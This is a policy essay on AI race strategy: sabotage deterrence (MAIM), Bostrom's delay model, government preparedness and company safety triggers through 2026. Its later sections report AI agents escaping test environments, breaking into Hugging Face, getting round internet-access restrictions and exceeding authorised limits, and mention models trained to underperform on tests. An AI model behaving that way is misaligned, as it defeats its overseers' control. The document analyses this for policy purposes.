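In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang object to an AI Manhattan Project because they think it wrongly assumes that China would accept permanent inferiority, or the risk that Americans would lose control of a superintelligence, without trying to prevent either. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang headed the data company Scale AI when the paper was published.

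*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which states sabotage any rival's bid for dominance through AI. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, however, states would attack before the rival succeeds, as in attempts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They would start with espionage and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks and, if those failed, to strikes on data centres. The hope is that the threat of sabotage will deter governments from starting a sprint, so that no attack is needed.

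States already have the means to stop a rival's AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the largest data centres are too big and hot to bury easily, that security at most laboratories is lax, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. They want governments to make the threat of such action more predictable by discussing which projects they would not tolerate, setting out the steps of escalation and eventually allowing inspections.

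### Early enough and clear enough

The threat needs a red line, a stage of development that triggers sabotage. Hendrycks proposes the point at which thousands of AI systems carry out AI research without human help. A rival has to detect this early enough to act, without mistaking something else for it.

The escalation ladder is useful only if AI progress is slow enough for governments to try one step at a time, and the likely pace is disputed. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the move from automated research to superintelligence at months to years, while David Abecassis, a critic they answer, thinks it could take days or weeks. Suppose it takes six months, and the rival needs two months to notice and another two for covert sabotage to take effect. That leaves two months for talks or a stronger attack. If it takes only three months, the rival has one month left when it notices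 and may go straight to missiles.

Governments are also likely to misread a rival's progress. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold writes that American analysts could see China stockpiling chips and infer a sprint when China is only preparing a national cloud service. They could also miss a new method that needs few chips. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025, even though the company was commercial and published its work.

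Invented figures can illustrate how often the alarm could be false. Suppose a rival has a 5% chance of crossing the line in a given year, and intelligence agencies detect 80% of real cases but also raise a false alarm in 10% of the other years. Real alarms then occur in 4% of years and false ones in 9.5%, so about 70% of alarms are false. A government that expects defeat to be permanent might strike anyway. With about a 30% chance that the alarm is real, a strike that is sure to work is worthwhile if defeat would be more than about 3.4 times as bad as the consequences of striking. People will therefore be willing to attack on weaker evidence if they believe more strongly that the first superintelligence will decide the race permanently.

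Allied governments accepted this kind of error when they attacked a heavy water plant in Norway in 1943, after Germany had decided against building a bomb. They were already at war with Germany, so attacking a harmless project had relatively minor consequences for them. An unnecessary attack on Chinese or American data centres in peacetime could start a war between nuclear powers.

METR's work at Anthropic is the best available indication of how hard detection would be. Even with the company's cooperation and eleven weeks of access, METR could give only a wide range for how much progress had sped up. A foreign spy agency would have to judge this with less information and a hostile company. The judgement might be easier once humans were no longer involved in the work at all, but by then little time would be left.

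MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that automation increases gradually, so a country can approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. It proposes drawing the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which are easier to see from outside. This rule would also forbid a great deal of useful AI, which MIRI accepts because it wants to prevent advanced AI altogether. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called in 2023 for an international moratorium, enforced by air strikes if necessary. China and the United States have both built their economic plans around large data centres, so neither would accept MIRI's proposed line today.

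Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a red line does not have to be exact. American generals have suggested that they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how devastating it would have to be, and no rival has yet taken down the American power grid. This is a fair point about vagueness, but it doesn't solve the problem of detection. Everyone would know if the grid went down, whereas a company can automate its research without anyone outside noticing.

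They also argue that any race to superintelligence risks false alarms and sudden breakthroughs, whether or not anyone adopts their plan. This is their strongest reply, since governments will spy on each other and prepare sabotage in any case. The argument supports their proposals for talks and inspections more than the threat itself, because a government that has publicly promised to act at a red line will find it harder to wait when the evidence is unclear.

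Sarah Kreps, writing in the collection on the AGI race, thinks instead that the danger comes mainly from a long period in which nobody knows how far anyone has got, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage argues in the same volume that speed makes companies and governments cut corners, and that they already do. The openness Kreps proposes would help, but governments in a hurry are usually more secretive. The likelier result is a fast race that is hard to observe, in which neither the state making a threat nor its target would have reliable information.

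### Would the threat deter anyone?

Even a well-timed threat has to persuade the rival to stop. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubt that it would. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, a country that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. The rival might therefore as well continue. If dominance is worth 100 and the project costs 4, a 5% chance of succeeding despite sabotage is enough to justify the project.

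MIRI thinks the chance would be higher than that, because sabotage usually only delays a project. Developers can restore a damaged model from an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably damaged only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games that MIRI's essay describes, players for the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both projects but didn't stop them. There were few games, however, and the players knew no secrets about real cyberweapons. To stop a determined rival, a government would have to threaten targets beyond the rival's AI projects, which makes war more likely.

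*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, a critique by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, adds that victims might not know who had attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this doesn't matter, because the threat is to ruin the project, and an attack does that whoever carries it out. They are right about a single attack, but a victim that cannot identify the attacker may retaliate against the wrong country. It may also mistake an accident for sabotage, since large training runs fail for ordinary reasons.

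Hendrycks and Khoja also say that the threat is worthwhile even if it fails to deter. A rival that went ahead would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. The delay is plausible, and seven months might be enough for a competitor to catch up. The evidence of intentions is weaker, because a country that fears attack has good reason to protect its data centres even if it isn't seeking dominance.

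MAIM conflicts directly with other proposals because it depends on data centres staying vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja advise governments not to harden them in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) instead recommends making the American AI industry more resilient, by analogy with the measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry. A country that can survive an attack has less reason to strike first in a crisis. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also prefers resilience and mutual restraint to threats of preventive war.

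Resilience seems the better aim if a short lead is usually temporary, because each side can then misjudge how close the other is and still recover. If a lead of a few months is decisive, protecting the leader's data centres removes a rival's only means of stopping it, which gives the rival a reason to attack before the protection is complete.

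## Slowing down and preparing to act: the choices of 2026

An alternative to sprinting or sabotage is to slow the race, which some of the people building the most capable AI systems asked for in 2026. In July, AI company staff published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argued for gaining an extra year or two. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments then cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its competitors did. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same, and Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right.

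Letting evaluators in does not by itself slow development. Coordination would, but no company can coordinate alone, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the industry didn't need it, pointing out that Meta had already delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. The delay shows that a company will hold back a product when it finds a fault in it, but it is weaker evidence that a company would do so when the danger is uncertain and a competitor is about to overtake it.

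President Trump rejects the idea. He does not fear losing control of AI and says that nobody can put the brakes on its development (iDNES.cz, 2026). Winter and Bullock want governments to prepare for transformative AI, but they also oppose a halt. They argue that research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian states, and that a treaty banning the most advanced AI has no realistic chance of becoming law soon in America or Europe. These are objections to stopping, though, and Amodei asked only for a year or two.

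### What a delay costs

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) tries to calculate how long it would be worth delaying superintelligence. He compares building it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that worked as intended might cure most of what kills them. Waiting gives safety researchers time to reduce the risk, but people die in the meantime. Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today and leaves future generations for later work.

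He starts with a choice between building superintelligence now and never building it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, they would have about 1,400. Let x be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once. Building it raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

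which is true for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the same calculation would put the limit at 33%.

A government can also wait, so Bostrom adds a rate of safety progress. Call the yearly death rate before superintelligence m₀ (1/40) and the rate afterwards m₁ (1/1,400), and let r be the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk. His formula implies that people should wait as long as the risk of catastrophe is above

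(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Suppose safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Then r is 0.105 and the threshold is about 19%. If the risk starts at 50%, it takes 9.4 years to fall that far. About 21% of the people alive at the start die while they wait, but the chance of surviving the launch rises from 50% to 81%. Life expectancy rises from 700 years to about 910. If the risk starts at 20%, the best delay is eight months, and at 5% it is zero.

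The table gives the best delay for other cases, calculated from the same formula.

| Risk at the start | Safety work removes 1% of the risk a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

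Delays are mostly short when safety work achieves almost nothing, because people die waiting and get little in return. They are also mostly short when safety work goes very fast, because it is soon finished. Long delays make sense when the risk is high and progress is slow but real.

The best delay also depends on other assumptions. If people value a year of life 3% less for each year they have to wait for it, the centuries they might gain count for much less, and the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year grows from eight months to more than two and a half years. Delays also lengthen when Bostrom assumes that people would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, and they shorten when he assumes that quality of life would be much better after superintelligence.

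The basic model probably overstates the harm of a short delay. It assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, a rate chosen to give people an average of 40 more years to live. The actual rate is about 0.75%, or about 62 million people a year at 170,000 deaths a day. It is lower because most people alive today are young enough that their deaths come later. A one-year delay has to cut a 20% risk by about two percentage points to be worthwhile at the model's death rate, but by only half a point at the actual rate.

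On Bostrom's own assumptions, then, Amodei's extra year needs to improve safety only slightly to be worthwhile. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for delay, since they would lose far more from extinction than from a late start. Bostrom showed in 2003 that even very long delays can be best on that view if they reduce the risk of extinction.

### When to use the delay

Bostrom would use the time differently from Amodei. He thinks a pause does most good once AGI exists but before its developers deploy it widely, because researchers can then study the actual system and use it to help with the safety work. He expects that work to advance very fast for a few weeks or months, fairly fast for about a year, and much more slowly after that. In many of his scenarios the best plan, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to speed up the development of AGI and then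 pause for months or a few years.

This plan has two weaknesses. The model puts all the risk of catastrophe at launch, but AI systems can do damage while their developers are still testing them. In 2026 Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests, as MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) recounts. The applications did no harm, but a far more capable system might do harm during testing. The plan also puts the pause when competition is fiercest. A developer that rushes to AGI, with others a few months behind, has little time left for safety.

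Bostrom's analysis of safety testing gives a government more useful guidance than any fixed delay would. He assumes that nobody knows how risky the first AGI is, and gives equal odds to seven levels of risk from 1% to 99%, which average 50%. He also assumes that a system's chance of failing a safety test equals its risk. A single pass then lowers the average estimate from 50% to about 20%, and a single failure raises it to about 80% (ignoring any safety work in between). The best plan is therefore a rule for responding to test results, which is useless if the people in charge would launch regardless of the results.

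He also worries about badly run pauses. If one comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when it matters. An exemption for national security could move the work into military laboratories. If chips and methods keep improving during a pause, AI may advance suddenly when the pause ends. An enforced global ban might never end, since nobody would be free to show that the technology had become safe.

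For these reasons Bostrom is most comfortable with a leading developer using its lead to take extra precautions, because such a pause ends when a competitor catches up. He concedes that no developer currently has much of a lead. If American and Chinese projects were level, he thinks both countries might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle. This is close to what Amodei wants, but the agreement and inspectors it requires do not yet exist.

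### Preparing without committing

Winter and Bullock think governments should build that kind of capacity now and put off most decisions about how to use it. They call this radical optionality. Their argument starts from four assumptions:

- Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, might arrive within ten years.
- Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what its risks and benefits will be, or how best to manage them.
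- A technology with such military importance will need some government oversight.
- The institutions to provide that oversight take years to build.

In a preview version of the essay, Winter and Bullock list five. The extra one is that the benefits of transformative AI will probably outweigh its risks. The argument works better without it, because someone who expects a disaster has at least as much reason as an optimist to want competent inspectors.

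Most of their measures would give governments better information. AI companies would publish their safety policies and confidentially report more sensitive matters, such as test results and security arrangements, to a federal office. Auditors would check whether companies followed their own policies. Employees could warn the government about serious dangers even when no law had been broken. California already protects employees who give such warnings, but only those whose job is to assess or manage catastrophic risks.

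They also want Congress to give a permanent legal basis and more money to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests AI models. Its British counterpart has roughly ten times as much funding. A reserve of private experts could help in an emergency, and government security specialists could set standards to protect AI models from theft.

Legal definitions should be easy to update. A 2024 California bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it, but if it had become law, DeepSeek's far cheaper training run would have made that threshold out of date within months. An agency could have changed the threshold much faster than the legislature could pass a new law.

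### Is the burden negligible?

Winter and Bullock claim that these measures would place negligible burdens on AI companies. Their best example is a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed and the government later abandoned. They estimate that it would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes but did not object to the basic idea.

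Sending the email takes little effort. Running the tests and writing up the results takes more, though the leading companies already do much of this. Audits take longer. METR's study of Anthropic, for example, took eleven weeks. If audits held up each release by two weeks (an invented figure) and rivals were seven months behind, each delay would use up about 7% of the lead. That may be worthwhile, but a company in a close race would not consider it negligible.

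Winter and Bullock acknowledge other drawbacks. Companies might have to defend themselves against frivolous lawsuits from former employees, and broad whistleblower rules could help people leave with trade secrets. Flexible definitions leave small companies unsure whether a rule will eventually apply to them. The cost threshold in the California bill was probably meant to reassure such companies. The whole package therefore imposes a small but real burden, and keeping it small depends on good drafting.

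Their claim that governments should spend an almost unlimited amount on keeping their options open is harder to accept. They argue that even a 5% chance of helping would repay the cost a thousand times over, but this reasoning would justify every measure, so it doesn't help a government choose between them. They also overlook the shortage of people. A government that hires fifty of the best safety researchers takes them away from other safety work, much as an early bomb project would have taken physicists from radar.

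A government can also know about a danger without having the power to stop it. Winter and Bullock deliberately leave out wider emergency powers, because a government could turn them against its critics or against companies it dislikes. Their concern is reasonable, but an office that finds a dangerous model will not respond much faster if it then has to wait for Congress, which passed only 27 laws in 2023. If-then rules, which they also suggest, could reduce this delay. The trigger for using an emergency power would be written into law, so legislators could debate and limit the power before anyone needs it.

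### What happened to the companies' triggers

AI companies have used rules like this for several years, and 2026 put two of them to the test.

Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model reaches the Critical level for hacking when, roughly, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached that level, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September it declared that Astra had crossed the threshold, the first time it had done so for any of its models. Two days later it began releasing Astra to selected customers. It limited the full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

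The trigger therefore worked as a rule about safeguards and access, and "Critical" did not mean that OpenAI would stop. Its longer stoppages followed accidents. In August it suspended part of its training for two weeks, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July. In September it paused most work in which its best models used outside tools, because an agent had got round restrictions on internet access. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of Astra's successor, which did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

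One explanation is that an accident is harder to dispute. A company whose model reaches a capability threshold has to judge whether its own safeguards are good enough, and it has a product waiting to be released. When an agent has already broken into another company's computers, the safeguards have plainly failed.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It had not yet had to apply that rule. Under the new one, it would pause only if it had a significant lead. The reasoning is that a company that pauses alone may just give the lead to a less careful competitor, leaving the public in as much danger as before, or more. But the new condition excuses companies from pausing in a close race, when they are under the most pressure to neglect safety, and if they all adopted it, none in such a race would have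 to stop first.

Amodei's September essay is consistent with this change, since he asked for coordination and did not offer to stop alone. The essay also shows why companies' own triggers are not enough. Testing carefully and reporting honestly delays a company, whereas one that tests badly never finds out that it has crossed the line.

### What a government trigger would need

A government can remove that penalty for honesty by applying the same rule to every company. The rule has to depend on an event that someone outside the company can verify, and "dangerous capability" is too vague. Clearer events include an agent reaching a computer outside its test environment, or a model breaking into a specified set of well-defended practice networks in an agreed share of attempts.

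The event has to count even when it happens inside the company, before any release. Officials also have to be able to carry out the response quickly. They might require the developer to move the model to more secure computers and delay its release for 60 days (again an invented figure) while government testers examine it. A fixed limit matters, given Bostrom's fear of pauses that never end. Officials would need legal authority for these steps and trained testers in place beforehand.

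Choosing a response in advance saves a government time, which may be short. If it takes four months to choose after the event, the length of tasks that AI can do will have doubled again at the recent rate. In the timing model, with a forecast centred on 2030, responding four months faster lowers the expected loss by about 3.3, while the hedge in that example costs 1.

Triggers can misfire. Companies may train models to do badly on the chosen test or stop just short of the threshold, and a test that suits this year's models may not be informative next year. An agency should therefore be able to revise the test, and a person should be able to cancel a false alarm within days. It seems sensible to make the first response mild and automatic and to leave drastic measures to elected officials.

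### What governments did

No government had adopted a trigger of this kind for the most advanced models by early December 2026. The table sorts the main steps into commitments (which bind someone), hedges, and delays (which put off a decision).

| Step | What it requires | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| EU enforcement powers, from 2 August | Legal duties for developers, backed by fines | Commitment |
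| EU postponement of its high-risk rules, July | Nothing until December 2027 or August 2028 | Delay |
| US–China dialogue, September | A channel for AI incidents and further talks | Hedge |
| White House accord, 29 September | Voluntary controls, without penalties | Weak hedge |
| Super Intelligence Force, October | A report within 120 days | Delay on rules, hedge on incident reporting |
| Company deadlines, 3 December | Auditors, standards and board review by set dates | Hedge |

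The heads of Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the White House accord along with Musk. They promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do, teams to run those controls, outside auditors, and an independent committee to oversee the teams. The document is one page long and has no penalties or timeline, and Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Trump called the accord morally binding. The same day, he ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Officials now say "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, not a system far beyond human ability.

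On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has no budget and no legal powers of its own. Another of its leaders, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over agents that escaped their test environments. The investigation may be justified, but it could make companies and evaluators more reluctant to volunteer bad news to the force, which depends on their cooperation.

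The Force adopted its charter on 15 October. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that this started the 120 days, so the recommendations are due around 12 February 2027. The Force asked the president's science advisers to assess the risks to computer networks and infrastructure, the biological risks, and the problem of keeping models under control. The first meeting did not cover new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The final report must also cover the dangers of too much regulation, according to *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* (Hindustan Times). Two Democrats in Congress, Lori Trahan and Josh Gottheimer, doubted that a task force could replace enforceable protections.

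So far the Force resembles the Uranium Committee of 1939, which also had access to a president and little else. The most promising difference is a planned system for AI companies to give the government early warning of hacks, breaches and attempts to get round safeguards. The Force is considering whether to make these reports compulsory. If it does, the government will have information it can use whatever the forecast. If reporting stays voluntary, the companies that officials most need to hear from will report the least.

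On 3 December officials met the signatories and set deadlines for some of the accord's promises. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company is to have an internal team and an outside auditor by 31 December, and to announce how it will check that its models do not enter other systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then.

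The deadlines make it possible to see who has failed to act, which the September document did not allow. But the auditors may start a month before there are any minimum standards to audit against, and those standards are internal. The White House has announced no penalty for missing a deadline. These steps will speed up a later response only if the government can see what the auditors find.

The dialogue with China is at an earlier stage. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a series of talks, with the next exchange due by November. The channel requires almost nothing of either side and could stop one from mistaking an accident for an attack. But it does not let either side check what the other is building, so it cannot yet support the kind of joint pause Bostrom describes.

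The European Union has gone furthest in law. Its AI Act already required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. It can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. People who report violations of the Act also gained legal protection that month.

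Days earlier, the EU had postponed the Act's rules for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring. Postponing those rules while keeping its powers over the most capable models is defensible, because harm from a particular use is easier to see and correct after the fact. The EU's main weakness is that most of the leading companies are American. The Commission can keep a dangerous model off the European market, but it cannot stop a company from training or using one in California.
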